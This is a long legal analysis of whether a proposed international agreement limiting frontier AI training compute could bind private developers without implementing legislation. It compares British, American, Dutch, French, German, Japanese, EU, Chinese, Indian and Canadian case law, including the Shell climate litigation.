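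Governments may also need a statute to charge licensing fees. During and after the First World War, the British Food Controller charged dairies twopence a gallon for a licence to buy milk. Although he had statutory powers over the milk trade, the courts held the charge unlawful because Parliament had not authorised it. Spending also needs the legislature's consent in most democracies. Phillimore quoted the American jurist James Kent, who thought that a legislature was morally obliged to vote the money a treaty required. His wording implies that officials could not take the money if the legislature refused.

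### A British developer after ratification

Suppose the United Kingdom has ratified the example agreement, Parliament has passed no legislation to implement it, and a developer in London carries on as before. The country has no existing statute on frontier AI that could bind the developer instead.

The developer first starts a training run that will use 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in the first clause. A prosecutor could not bring a charge, because no offence is defined by the amount of computation used. The Information Commissioner could investigate if the training data included personal information the company had no right to use, and the competition authority could act against an unlawful agreement with a supplier, but neither could intervene merely because the run had passed 10^24 FLOP.

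A rival company might have the strongest grievance, especially if it had cancelled its own training run to respect the treaty. If it sued the developer, its claim would fail for the same reason as the tin creditors' claims. If it sued the government for allowing the breach, *SC* suggests that the court would decline to decide whether the treaty had been breached. The rival would have a better claim if it had a contract requiring the developer to follow the treaty, because Lord Oliver accepted in the Tin Council case that a court may have to interpret a treaty when two parties have written its terms into their own agreement. A cloud provider, for example, could sue a customer that had broken a contractual promise to stay under the treaty limit.

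The second clause requires the developer to get approval for a run of 5×10^23 FLOP. Ministers could probably open an approvals office and publish an application form without new legislation, if they had the money. Cautious companies might apply, but a company that ignored the office would commit no offence, and a refusal would have practically no legal force.

Under the International Organisations Act 1968, ministers could give the coalition's monitoring body the legal capacities of a company, and certain immunities, through an order approved by both Houses of Parliament. The Tin Council received its capacities in this way. The monitoring body could then rent an office in London and sign contracts with willing developers, but its inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre if the owner refused. A developer that accepted monitoring would bear the cost and delay while a competitor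 that refused avoided both, and no court could order the competitor to take part.

The third clause would require the developer to move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Suppose it keeps 200 of the chips in its own building. Without a statute, owning them is lawful, so possession alone would not give the police grounds for a search warrant or officials the power to confiscate them. The prerogative to destroy property in wartime would not apply in peacetime. A regulator could ask for a list of chips, but the developer could refuse. If a rival told the government where the chips were, the government could still only ask the developer to move them.

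Ministers might be able to pressure developers in other ways, including as customers or through statutes passed for other purposes, but the dualist argument concerns only legal duty.

On this argument, a single Act could cover later changes to the treaty's thresholds. The 1972 Act on EU law was "ambulatory", meaning it gave effect to EU rules as they stood at any given time, although ministers still needed a statute to bring new EU treaties within it. An AI Act could give effect to the agreement's thresholds in the same way. It would have to require officials to publish each new threshold before it took effect, because a developer cannot follow a limit it has no way to discover.

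### Promises that a government never carries out

Critics of dualism object that it lets a government take credit abroad for duties that it never performs at home. For example, the United Kingdom ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1991, but thirty years later the claimants in *SC* could not rely on it. Under an AI agreement, the other parties might cut back their own training in return for a British promise that no British court would enforce.

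The usual reply is that the United Kingdom normally changes its law before it ratifies a treaty, which is sensible because the government would be in breach from the first day if the law fell short. Parliament passed the International Criminal Court Act in May 2001, for instance, and the government ratified the court's founding treaty that October. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a closer parallel to an AI agreement because it combines a prohibition with inspections. In March 1998 Parliament passed an Act that made it an offence to cause a nuclear explosion and allowed inspectors to enter premises, and the government ratified the treaty the following month. If ministers treated the example agreement the same way, the London developer would already have a statutory duty on the day of ratification.

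This reply is good but incomplete, because the 2010 Act does not require the government to legislate first, and the government decides for itself whether existing law is adequate. British governments have generally maintained that they can comply with the children's convention through existing laws and policies, without incorporating it. A government could make a similar claim about a duty to take "appropriate measures" on AI, but it could hardly claim that existing law already prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. The practice of legislating first is therefore likely to be more reliable for a precise agreement than for a vague one.

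The practice can also take a long time. The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women in 2012 and ratified it in 2022, after Parliament had extended the reach of several criminal offences. It signed the Hague Convention on protecting cultural property in war in 1954 and ratified it in 2017. The nuclear test ban took only about eighteen months from signature to ratification, but even a delay that short could give a British developer time to start and finish a training run above the limit after the government had signed the agreement.

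## The case that a ratified treaty can bind developers directly

Implementing legislation would matter much less if courts could apply a treaty directly to companies. American courts already do this with some treaties. For example, a passenger injured in an accident on a flight from Paris to New York can sue the airline under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which has been in force in the United States since November 2003 even though Congress never passed a statute to implement it. Supporters of direct application argue that an AI treaty could bind developers in the same way if negotiators wrote it for courts to apply.

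### Two treaties that govern companies

The Montreal Convention contains nearly everything a judge needs to decide a case. Article 17 makes the airline liable if an accident on board or during boarding or disembarking kills or injures a passenger. Other articles specify which countries' courts can hear the claim and give the passenger two years to bring it. The airline must pay for proven losses up to a set amount, now roughly $200,000, even if it was not at fault.

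Some of the wording still needs interpretation. In 1985 the US Supreme Court had to decide what "accident" meant in the Warsaw Convention, the Montreal Convention's predecessor, after a passenger went deaf in one ear during a normal descent. It held that an accident must be an unexpected or unusual event outside the passenger, so an ordinary change in cabin pressure did not count. Judges routinely settle such questions, and they were still able to apply the treaty.

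Inflation erodes the Convention's liability limits, a problem that an AI agreement would share, so the Convention also provides for updating them. The International Civil Aviation Organization reviews the limits every five years, and if prices have risen by more than 10%, it notifies member states of new ones. These take effect six months later unless a majority of member states object. The limits that airlines face in American courts have risen several times in this way without a vote in Congress.

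The other common example is the UN convention on contracts for the international sale of goods, in force in the United States since 1988. It applies by default when the buyer and seller have their places of business in different member countries. The seller must deliver goods that match the contract, the buyer must pay for them, and whoever breaks the contract owes damages. In 1995 a federal appeals court called the convention self-executing and held an American company liable under it for selling an Italian manufacturer air-conditioner compressors that did not match the sample.

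Both treaties identify the private party, set out its duties and specify what it owes if it breaches them. A limit on training could identify the developer and its duties just as clearly. But an injured passenger or a cheated buyer has a loss to sue over, whereas a training run above 10^24 FLOP may harm nobody in particular, at least until much later. Companies can also exclude the sales convention from their contracts, and an AI agreement could hardly let developers opt out in the same way.

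### How American courts decide

The constitutional argument for direct application is strong. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", alongside federal statutes. The framers included it partly because states had been ignoring the 1783 peace treaty with Britain, which protected British creditors. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court applied that treaty to a private debt, although a Virginia law had let the debtors clear it by paying the state. The treaty meant the debtors had to pay again, but the debt itself came from an ordinary contract.

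The distinction between treaties that courts can apply and those they cannot comes from *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over a Spanish grant of land in what had become Louisiana. In an 1819 treaty, Spain and the United States had agreed that certain Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, read this as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants rather than as a confirmation in itself, so the claimant lost. If the treaty had used the words "hereby confirmed", he wrote, it would have acted directly on the grants and repealed any conflicting Acts of Congress.

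Four years after *Foster*, the Court reached the opposite result on the same article. This time it considered the Spanish text, which it had not done in *Foster*. A verb that the English text rendered differently indicated in Spanish that the treaty itself confirmed the landowners' grants.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder, and the police had not told him of his treaty right to contact the Mexican consulate. Mexico took his case and 50 others to the International Court of Justice, which held in 2004 that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences. No one disputed that this judgment bound the United States internationally, but the Supreme Court held that it did not bind the Texas courts.

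The majority relied mainly on the text of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. It read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, since the Charter did not say that states "shall" or "must" comply. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance was also political, because the other state could only go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority gave weight to the executive branch's view that the treaties created no domestic law, and noted that nobody had identified another country that treated such judgments as binding in its own courts.

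President George W. Bush had told state courts to give effect to the international judgment. The Court held that he could not use a non-self-executing treaty to create binding domestic rules, because only Congress could turn such a treaty into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, before the judgment had been carried out. A president who ratified a non-self-executing AI treaty would face the same obstacle in ordering developers to obey it, although presidents can also make some agreements on their own authority.

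Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority was looking for words that treaties seldom contain. Countries incorporate treaties in different ways, so negotiators have little reason to specify how one country's courts should treat the text. Breyer would have weighed several factors, including the treaty's subject and whether judges could practically enforce it. The majority replied that this approach would leave senators unsure what they were voting for. Breyer's account of how diplomats work is somewhat persuasive, but drafters of an AI agreement now know what American judges look for.

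The word "shall" is not enough to make a clause self-executing, since it appeared in the clause held not to be self-executing in *Foster*. It also matters who has to act, because an instruction to a judge leaves a legislature with less to do than an instruction to a government. Mulligan cites a 2021 appeals court ruling that a clause was self-executing because it said national courts "shall" enforce arbitration agreements.

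### What the Senate can add, and what only Congress can do

Even if the text is suitable, the Senate can prevent a treaty from becoming domestic law when it consents to ratification. It did so with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by declaring the main articles non-self-executing. Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, sued after American drug agents arranged to have him kidnapped and brought to the United States. In 2004, the Supreme Court relied on the declaration when it held that he could not enforce the Covenant in federal court. *Alvarez-Machain II* (Halberstam, 2010) examines this part of the ruling.

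The Senate can also declare a treaty self-executing. Opinio Juris' *Medellin* (2008) describes how, a few months after the Supreme Court's decision, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee proposed such a declaration for each of 49 treaties on extradition and legal assistance. A president must accept the Senate's conditions to ratify a treaty, so whether an AI treaty was self-executing would depend largely on the senators needed to reach a two-thirds majority. Some of them might support the treaty only if Congress kept control over how it applied to American companies.

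A self-executing treaty probably cannot do everything that a statute can. According to Mulligan, lower courts have said that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, and others have suggested that it cannot create criminal liability or raise revenue, because the Constitution leaves these powers to Congress. A federal court wrote in 1925 that treaties requiring payments "were ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". The Supreme Court has not decided the issue directly, but a government would be unwise to design an AI regime that works only if the Court disagrees with the lower courts.

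It is also uncertain whether Congress must pass the laws a treaty needs. In 1796, when the House of Representatives debated whether to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had no right to refuse. James Madison thought that members had to use their own judgement, as with any other bill. No court has settled the argument, so the other parties to an AI agreement could not count on an American judge to make Congress pass a law providing for inspectors.

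Congress clearly has the power to pass laws implementing a treaty. A 1916 treaty protected birds that migrated between the United States and Canada, and Missouri argued that the statute implementing it invaded powers the Constitution reserves to the states. Lower courts had struck down a similar statute before the treaty existed. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the later statute, holding that if a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws needed to carry it out, even on subjects that might otherwise belong to the states.

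Some Supreme Court justices and others have criticized this reasoning. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court avoided the dispute by reading a chemical weapons statute narrowly, so that it did not cover a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's mailbox. A frontier AI law would be less vulnerable to this criticism, because Congress could also rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce. *Holland* would be most useful if a court doubted that some part of the law, perhaps a rule for a university's own chips, regulated commerce.

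A treaty can be domestic law without letting anyone sue under it. Ramsey (2015) treats these as separate questions, and in *Medellín* the Court noted a presumption that treaties do not give private people a right to sue, even when the treaties benefit them. If an AI treaty bound developers but did not mention lawsuits, a developer that had cancelled a training run to comply would probably have no claim against a rival that broke the treaty.

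### The Netherlands, France, Germany and Japan

The Dutch constitution is unusually favourable to treaties. Under Article 93, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone become binding once the government has published them. Under Article 94, courts may not apply a Dutch statute that conflicts with such a provision, even if parliament passed the statute later. Parliament normally has to approve the treaty first, but its approval can be tacit.

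A 2014 Dutch case about smoking in cafés is the best evidence of how far a treaty can bind private businesses directly. Dutch law banned smoking in cafés but exempted small ones without staff. An association of non-smokers challenged the exemption under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in which "each Party" promises to adopt and implement effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the clause could apply directly, even though it left the government some choice of means, because the result it required was unconditional and precise enough. The ruling ended the exemption, so a treaty addressed to governments changed what private businesses had to do. However, the treaty had this effect by removing an exception to a ban that parliament had already enacted. A developer would be in the same position only if Dutch law already banned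 the relevant training but exempted that developer.

The French constitution also gives treaties domestic force. Article 55 ranks a properly ratified and published treaty above statutes, on condition that the other party applies it too. In 2012, in a case about migrants' access to housing, France's highest administrative court held that a clause addressed to states can still have direct effect, provided that it is not concerned solely with relations between states and needs no further measure to affect individuals. Article 53 requires an Act of Parliament before France ratifies several kinds of treaty, including those that change matters governed by statute, so parliament would almost certainly vote on a treaty that banned training.

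In Germany, a treaty can bind developers through the statute that approves it. Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires a federal law to approve any treaty on a subject of federal legislation. This law is usually very short, with the treaty attached, and it gives the treaty the force of federal law. Courts can then apply any clause that is clear enough. People who think only a statute can bind developers could cite the approving law, but it might add no definitions, penalties or regulator to what the treaty provides.

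In Japan, the Diet approves treaties, and Article 98 of the constitution requires the country to observe them faithfully. The usual view is that treaties rank above statutes. The UN sales convention has applied there since 2009 without an implementing statute. But courts have been cautious about finding treaty clauses precise enough to apply, and the government generally changes any conflicting or inadequate law before it joins a treaty. Japan would therefore probably legislate for an AI agreement even though its constitution might not require it.

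### Direct effect in the European Union

Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) provides that agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states, but it does not mention companies. To rely on such an agreement, a company or individual has to show that the agreement has direct effect. Under the test used by the EU's Court of Justice, the nature and general scheme of the agreement must allow direct effect, and the particular clause must be unconditional and sufficiently precise, with no need for a later measure.

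Shipping organisations failed the first part in *Intertanko* (2008). They argued that an EU directive penalising pollution from ships conflicted with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Court refused to test the directive against the convention because the convention mainly balances the interests of states. Ships enjoy its freedoms through the country whose flag they fly, so it gave shipowners no rights of their own.

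In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), American airlines challenged the EU's decision to make them pay for carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. A clause in the Kyoto Protocol required wealthy states to pursue cuts in aviation emissions through the International Civil Aviation Organization, but the Court found it too open-ended for the airlines to rely on. The Court let them rely on parts of the "Open Skies" air transport agreement between the EU and the United States, which gave airlines specific rights, but found that the EU had not breached those parts.

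In both cases, companies were trying to use treaties to protect themselves. A better precedent for binding a private body is the 2005 case of Igor Simutenkov, a Russian footballer at the Spanish club Tenerife. Spain's football federation limited the number of non-European players a club could field. An agreement between the EU and Russia said that the EU and its member states "shall ensure" equal working conditions for Russians in legal employment, and the Court held that Simutenkov could rely on it against the federation. The wording was addressed to governments, but it restricted a private organisation because the result was clear and a court could achieve it by refusing to apply the federation's rule. A training limit would require more of a court, which would have to create a prohibition and then find a way to enforce it.

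### China's unsettled practice

A treaty led by Washington and Beijing would also have to work in China. The Chinese constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify important treaties, but it does not define a ratified treaty's effect in domestic law. Chinese courts have applied the UN sales convention directly for decades. For many years the main authority for doing so was a 1986 statute under which treaties prevailed over conflicting civil law in cases with a foreign element. The Civil Code replaced that statute in 2021 and did not repeat the rule.

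China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 does not say whether a treaty can bind a company without further legislation. Article 30 requires China to perform its treaties in good faith and says that they must not conflict with the constitution. Article 31 says the state will take appropriate measures to implement and apply treaties, but that doing so must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest.

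At the end of 2023, China's Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation that largely restored the old approach in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element. The interpretation does not cover public regulation, such as a ban on large training runs in Hangzhou. The closest comparison may be trade law, where under a 2002 judicial rule, courts must decide administrative cases under Chinese laws and regulations rather than apply World Trade Organization agreements directly. On that evidence, Beijing would probably implement the example agreement through a domestic law or regulation, and a foreign government should not assume that ratification had bound Chinese developers.

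### Why "each Party agrees to ban" tends to fail

The example agreement by Scher and colleagues words its ban on large training runs as a promise by governments. In plain language, its first clause means "Nobody may train an AI model using more than 10^24 FLOP", but the clause itself begins "Each Party agrees to ban and prohibit AI training" above the thresholds. Each government also agrees not to permit such training by any entity within its jurisdiction. The draft's opening article is similar. Under *Article I* in the version on the website of a related book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each party "shall prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. MIRI, the institute behind the draft, notes in its *Summary* (2026) that this article follows the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is also a set of promises by states.

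An American judge would probably treat the training clause like the promise in *Foster*. Although the clause gives a precise number, it commits the government to enacting a ban. The draft's remedies support the same reading because they are measures between governments, such as sanctions and, ultimately, disabling chips. Scher and colleagues do not seem to expect the clause to bind developers directly either. As precedents for restricting private industry, they cite American statutes that implemented the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer.

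This wording fares better under the Dutch test, because under the café case the required result must be clear, and 10^24 is clearer than "effective measures". A claimant might well persuade a Dutch court that the Netherlands had failed to do what it promised, but would find it harder to show that a developer had broken a ban the state had not yet enacted. In the EU, the clause would probably fail because it depends on a later measure. The Court of Justice might also find, as it did with the law of the sea, that an agreement built around governments checking on one another was not meant to apply directly to companies.

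The other two clauses have further problems. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft requires written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, and either country can refuse. An American court would have to decide whether a Chinese official could, without any Act of Congress, veto a company's work in California, which raises constitutional questions well beyond self-execution. Article IV of the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would treat 30 days' silence from an international agency as approval unless the agency asked for more time. A judge could apply that more easily, but only if the agency existed and had staff.

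The draft requires each government to ensure that large chip clusters are in monitored facilities within 120 days. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a large cluster. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay compensation. If so, Congress would have to provide the money.

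### A clause addressed to developers

Negotiators could redraft the first clause with these tests in mind:

> No person within the jurisdiction of a Party may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. This prohibition applies directly to individuals and companies, as law in each Party, from the day this Agreement enters into force for that Party. At the request of a Party's government, its courts shall order anyone who breaches or is about to breach the prohibition to stop.

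The first sentence names the people it binds and the act it forbids. The second serves the same purpose as "hereby" in *Foster*, and the third is an instruction to judges of the kind that succeeded in the arbitration case. The draft already contains most of the definitions a court would need. For example, it defines a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training, and it sets a fixed rule for counting operations in different number formats. Lawyers would still argue about whether two linked runs were one, but this is no worse than arguing about what counts as an accident on an aircraft.

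This version would probably pass the American test unless the Senate declared it non-self-executing. In that case, a court would have to choose between the declaration and the treaty's own words, and *Medellín* and the Alvarez-Machain case suggest that it would follow the declaration. Congress could also override the clause later with an ordinary statute.

In the Netherlands, the clause would fit Article 93 well. It should also meet the EU's requirement of precision, and its second sentence would make it hard to argue that the parties meant to bind only states. Some doubt remains because the leading EU cases do not involve a treaty that by itself imposed a regulatory ban on a company. In the United Kingdom, the new wording would still not bind developers until Parliament acted.

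Changes to the threshold would be less secure. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the US and China must both agree to keep the change. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the ozone treaty had made after ratification, partly because of doubts about letting an international body make American law. A formula in the treaty, like the one for airline liability, would be safer, but no index of algorithmic progress is as widely accepted as the inflation figures.

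Enforcement would depend on the courts' existing powers. An American developer that ignored a court order could face heavy fines for contempt, and its executives could go to prison. The Attorney General might not need a statute to seek the order. In 1925 the Supreme Court said that the federal government needed no statute to authorise its suit against Chicago's sanitary district for taking too much water from Lake Michigan. The government had sued partly to carry out a treaty with Britain, which was acting on Canada's behalf. But a statute already prohibited taking the water without permission, so the case does not show that a treaty alone could have supplied the prohibition. Dutch civil law may provide a stronger basis for enforcement because it generally treats the breach of a legal duty as a wrong against those whom the duty protects, though a rival company would have to show that the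 training limit was meant to protect it.

Criminal penalties, inspectors and rights of entry would still need a statute, and the clause sets no fine for a completed run. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers for breaching the Act, but not for breaching a treaty.

These gaps are serious because training is fast. On the same assumptions as for the 16-chip cluster, a developer with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. To get an order in time, a government would in practice have to know about the run before it started. The draft requires governments to report large training runs to the coalition in advance, but a government would still need some power under its own law to make the developer tell it first.

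## The case that courts can apply treaty norms through interpretation

A treaty that is not part of national law can still affect a judgment, because judges often have to decide what some other rule means. A word in a statute may have two meanings, a minister may have a broad power to act in the public interest, or the law may require companies to take reasonable care. In such cases, a lawyer can rely on consistent interpretation and ask the judge to prefer the answer that fits the country's treaty obligations.

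Supporters of this approach can accept the dualist rule that ratification alone puts no duties on companies. They argue that an AI agreement could still affect a developer's duties without new legislation, through laws that already apply to the developer.

### Reading an unclear statute

The American version of the practice is named after a schooner, the *Charming Betsy*. In 1800 the United States was fighting an undeclared naval war with France, and Congress had banned anyone living in the United States or under its protection from trading with French territory. Jared Shattuck, a merchant born in Connecticut, had settled on the Danish island of St Thomas and sworn allegiance to the Danish king. He bought the American-built schooner there, renamed it the *Charming Betsy* and sent it towards the French colony of Guadeloupe. A French privateer captured it on the way, and an American frigate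 then took it from the French. The frigate's captain claimed that Shattuck had broken the trade ban.

In 1804 the US Supreme Court ruled for Shattuck. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that courts should not read an Act of Congress to violate the law of nations "if any other possible construction remains". Because Denmark was neutral, the Court read the ban as not covering Shattuck, who lived and traded as a Danish subject. He recovered the ship and the proceeds of its cargo.

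That case involved general rules about neutral trade, but American courts have since applied the principle to international agreements. Mulligan cites a 1982 example, *Weinberger v. Rossi*. A statute barred the US military from discriminating against American job applicants at overseas bases unless a "treaty" allowed it. The Navy preferred Filipino workers at a base in the Philippines under an executive agreement that the Senate had not approved. The Supreme Court read "treaty" to include such agreements, partly to keep the United States from breaking its promise.

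In 1988 a federal judge took the principle much further. Congress had ordered the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to close its offices in the United States, but an agreement with the United Nations protected the PLO's mission in New York. Because the statute did not mention the mission, the judge held that Congress had not meant to close it.

In all three cases, the principle made a statute cover less than it otherwise might have. Stopping a training run would usually require a judge to make a statute cover more, which is harder to justify to the company concerned. It is also unclear whether the principle applies to treaties that are not self-executing. In a 2006 case about mute swans, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, argued that it should not, because Congress has not made such treaties part of domestic law. The example agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would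 probably not be self-executing.

British courts presume that Parliament means to comply with the country's treaties. In 1966 the Court of Appeal used a convention on valuing imports to interpret a customs statute that did not mention it. The presumption applies only if the statute's wording is unclear, and Lord Diplock later described it as applying to statutes passed after the treaty and on the same subject. A lawyer would therefore struggle to argue that the Data Protection Act 2018 contains an unstated limit on computation that governments agreed years later.

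### Controlling an official's discretion

Statutes often give officials discretion, and a treaty might limit how they can use it. The House of Lords rejected one such argument in *Brind* (1991). The Home Secretary had banned broadcasters from airing the voices of people speaking for the IRA and several other groups in Northern Ireland. Journalists argued that he had to use his power in line with the European Convention on Human Rights, which was not yet part of British law. The Lords held that the statute gave him a broad power but not an ambiguous one, so the presumption that Parliament intends to comply with treaties did not apply.

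The High Court of Australia was more receptive in *Teoh* (1995). Immigration officials had refused residence to Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian citizen convicted of heroin offences, and ordered his deportation. He was married to an Australian woman and was helping to raise the young children in their household. Australia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration, but Parliament had not incorporated it into domestic law.

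The judges held, by four to one, that ratification created a "legitimate expectation" that officials would follow the Convention. An official who intended to depart from it first had to warn the people affected and give them a chance to object. Teoh won only a fresh decision, and the government could still have deported him after following the proper procedure. Justice McHugh, dissenting, noted that Australia was a party to about 900 treaties. He thought the majority's approach would let ministers change the duties of officials across the country just by ratifying a treaty.

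About a month after the ruling in *Teoh*, two ministers declared that joining a treaty should not lead anyone to expect officials to follow it. Parliament never passed the bills that would have put this into law. But in 2003, in another deportation case, four of the five High Court judges criticised the reasoning in *Teoh*, and in 2012 four judges of the court wrote that courts should disregard the phrase "legitimate expectation". The High Court has not formally overruled *Teoh*, but a lawyer in an AI case could not rely on it with much confidence.

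Canadian courts have kept more of the idea. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had worked in Canada without permanent status for eleven years and had four children there. When she asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, an immigration officer refused, relying on a colleague's notes that complained about the cost of supporting her and her children. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada sent the case to a different officer because the notes gave a reasonable impression of bias and the decision gave too little weight to the children's interests. Most of the judges said the values in the children's convention could help a court decide whether an official had acted reasonably, even though Canada had not made the convention part of its domestic law. Two judges disagreed on this point, objecting that it let Baker achieve indirectly what she could not achieve by suing under the convention.

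The same court was more cautious in *Québec inc.* (2020). A construction company was fined the minimum of about 30,000 Canadian dollars for working without the right licence, and claimed that this was cruel and unusual treatment under the Canadian constitution. The court held unanimously that this protection covers only human beings. Five of the nine judges added that international law should support or confirm a reading of the constitution rather than determine it, and that instruments that do not bind Canada carry less weight than those that do. Three others thought this downgraded international sources that the court had long used.

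However, in 2023 the Canadian court set aside an immigration tribunal's decision because the tribunal had ignored the Refugee Convention. The immigration statute itself required officials to apply it in line with Canada's human rights treaties. An AI statute could contain a similar requirement, which would give judges a much firmer basis for using the agreement than a general presumption does.

The British approach has changed little since *Brind*. After a minister approved a policy in favour of a third runway at Heathrow in 2018, campaigners argued that the Paris climate agreement was government policy, which the planning statute required him to address. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that ratifying a treaty is not in itself a statement of policy. In 2023, in a case about public finance for a gas project in Mozambique, the Court of Appeal held that officials needed only a "tenable" view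 that their decision was consistent with the Paris Agreement, even if the judges would have reached a different view.

### Filling a gap where no statute exists

The Supreme Court of India went furthest in *Vishaka* (1997). In 1992 several men raped Bhanwari Devi, a village worker in a government programme in Rajasthan, after she had tried to stop a child marriage. Women's groups then petitioned the Court about the wider problem of sexual harassment at work. Employers had no statutory duty to prevent it, and women often had no way to complain within their workplace.

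The court relied on the constitution's guarantees of equality, liberty and the right to work, and interpreted them using the UN convention on discrimination against women, which India had ratified in 1993. It then wrote guidelines that defined sexual harassment and required employers to prevent it and to set up complaints committees. Each committee had to have a woman in the chair, women as at least half of its members, and someone from outside the organisation. The guidelines were to bind as law until Parliament legislated.

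This is the closest any of these courts has come to writing a statute from a treaty. But the treaty supplemented constitutional rights that the court already had power to enforce. The Solicitor General, who represented the government, had helped with the guidelines, so the court was not overriding an unwilling government. The court also asked the central and state governments to consider legislation requiring private employers to follow the guidelines, so it evidently saw limits to what it could achieve alone.

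Compliance was poor. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that many employers and several states still had not done what *Vishaka* required, and ordered them to act. Parliament passed a statute in 2013, sixteen years after the judgment, with fines for employers that failed to set up a committee. Until then, women could cite the *Vishaka* rules, and some employers adopted them.

### Giving content to a duty of care

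The most relevant test for a limit on training is a climate case against Shell. Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code makes it unlawful to breach unwritten standards of proper social conduct, much as the law of negligence elsewhere requires reasonable care. Milieudefensie (2026), the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, says it started the case in 2018 with six other organisations. They argued that Shell was breaching this duty by not reducing its emissions quickly enough.

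In May 2021 the District Court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel as well as from its own operations. JD Supra explains that the claimants could not invoke the European Convention on Human Rights directly against Shell. Instead, the court used the UN's non-binding principles on business and human rights to help interpret the duty of care. Shell had to achieve the required result for its own activities, but only make significant best efforts with suppliers and customers. In *The Netherlands / The Hague Court of Appeal / ECLI:NLGHDHA:2024:2100*, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights called the ruling groundbreaking because lawyers had assumed that one private party could not invoke human rights against another.

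The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) removed the percentage by which Shell had to cut its emissions, but held that companies like Shell must still limit their emissions even where no regulation explicitly requires it. It found the rights to life and to private life "decisive" in interpreting the standard of care. Shell had argued that climate policy was a matter for legislators, who had chosen not to set percentages for individual companies. The court rejected this as a general objection, because neither the EU nor the Dutch legislature had said that a company complying with existing climate laws had no further duty.

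The claim for a percentage cut in emissions failed for different reasons. Shell already planned to cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by slightly more than the claimants wanted, and by the end of 2023 it had cut them by 31% from their 2016 level. The court therefore found no threatened breach that an order could prevent.

Customers' emissions made up about 95% of the total on the claimants' figures. For these, the court thought the 45% figure was too general, because it was an average for the whole world and every industry. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning another company's coal, for example, Shell's reported emissions would rise while the world's might fall. The court considered narrower figures for oil and gas, but the estimates before it ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil alone. The estimates also kept changing, as when the International Energy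 Agency's pathway went from a 35% cut in oil by 2030 in its 2021 report to 28% in its 2023 update.

The court added that an order might achieve nothing. About two-thirds of the customer emissions Shell reported came from oil and gas that other companies produced and Shell resold. Shell could comply by giving up some of this trade, which other sellers would probably take over. The court accepted that limits on production would be harder for the market to absorb, but the 2021 order had left Shell free to choose how to comply.

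Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settles. The law firm Freshfields attributes Shell's success largely to the campaigners framing their claim narrowly around a specific target. The campaigners have since brought a second case about Shell's investments in new oil and gas fields, where, as Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* notes, Shell has decisive control.

Both sides argued the first case before the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, said it made no sense to find a duty under a broad standard and then demand scientific consensus on an exact figure before deciding what the duty required. Shell maintains that a reduction order has no basis in law and that the campaigners are in effect asking judges to design climate policy. The Supreme Court had not ruled by late November. In *Shell's contradictions and our response*, Milieudefensie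 expected the opinion of the court's independent adviser by the end of 2026 and a judgment in the first half of 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) allowed for a judgment as late as the third quarter. Insurance Journal (2026) points out that the judges could also ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance or send the case back to an appeal court, so their decision may not end the case.

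### Would a limit on training fare better?

Despite Shell's success on appeal, a Dutch court might still apply a numerical limit on training. The court in Shell's case could not work out the company's share of the 45% figure, which described what the world as a whole should achieve. The example agreement limits each training run to 10^24 FLOP, so a judge would not have to divide a global total among developers. The judge would also not have to choose between rival experts, because the governments would already have agreed on a number. If one developer cancelled a run, a competitor could not lawfully do it instead in any country that had implemented the agreement.

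Other difficulties would remain. The agreement's parties could change the threshold, and the appeal court was reluctant to base a fixed order on a figure that might change. Claimants would also have to show that the developer was about to exceed the limit, which they could rarely do if it kept its plans secret. The Shell judges started from human rights already well established in climate cases, whereas claimants in an AI case would probably have to argue that very large training runs endanger the right to life, using the agreement as evidence of where governments thought the danger began. A court might accept this, but 10^24 FLOP is a deliberately cautious limit, and a developer could point to models trained with more compute that had caused no disaster.

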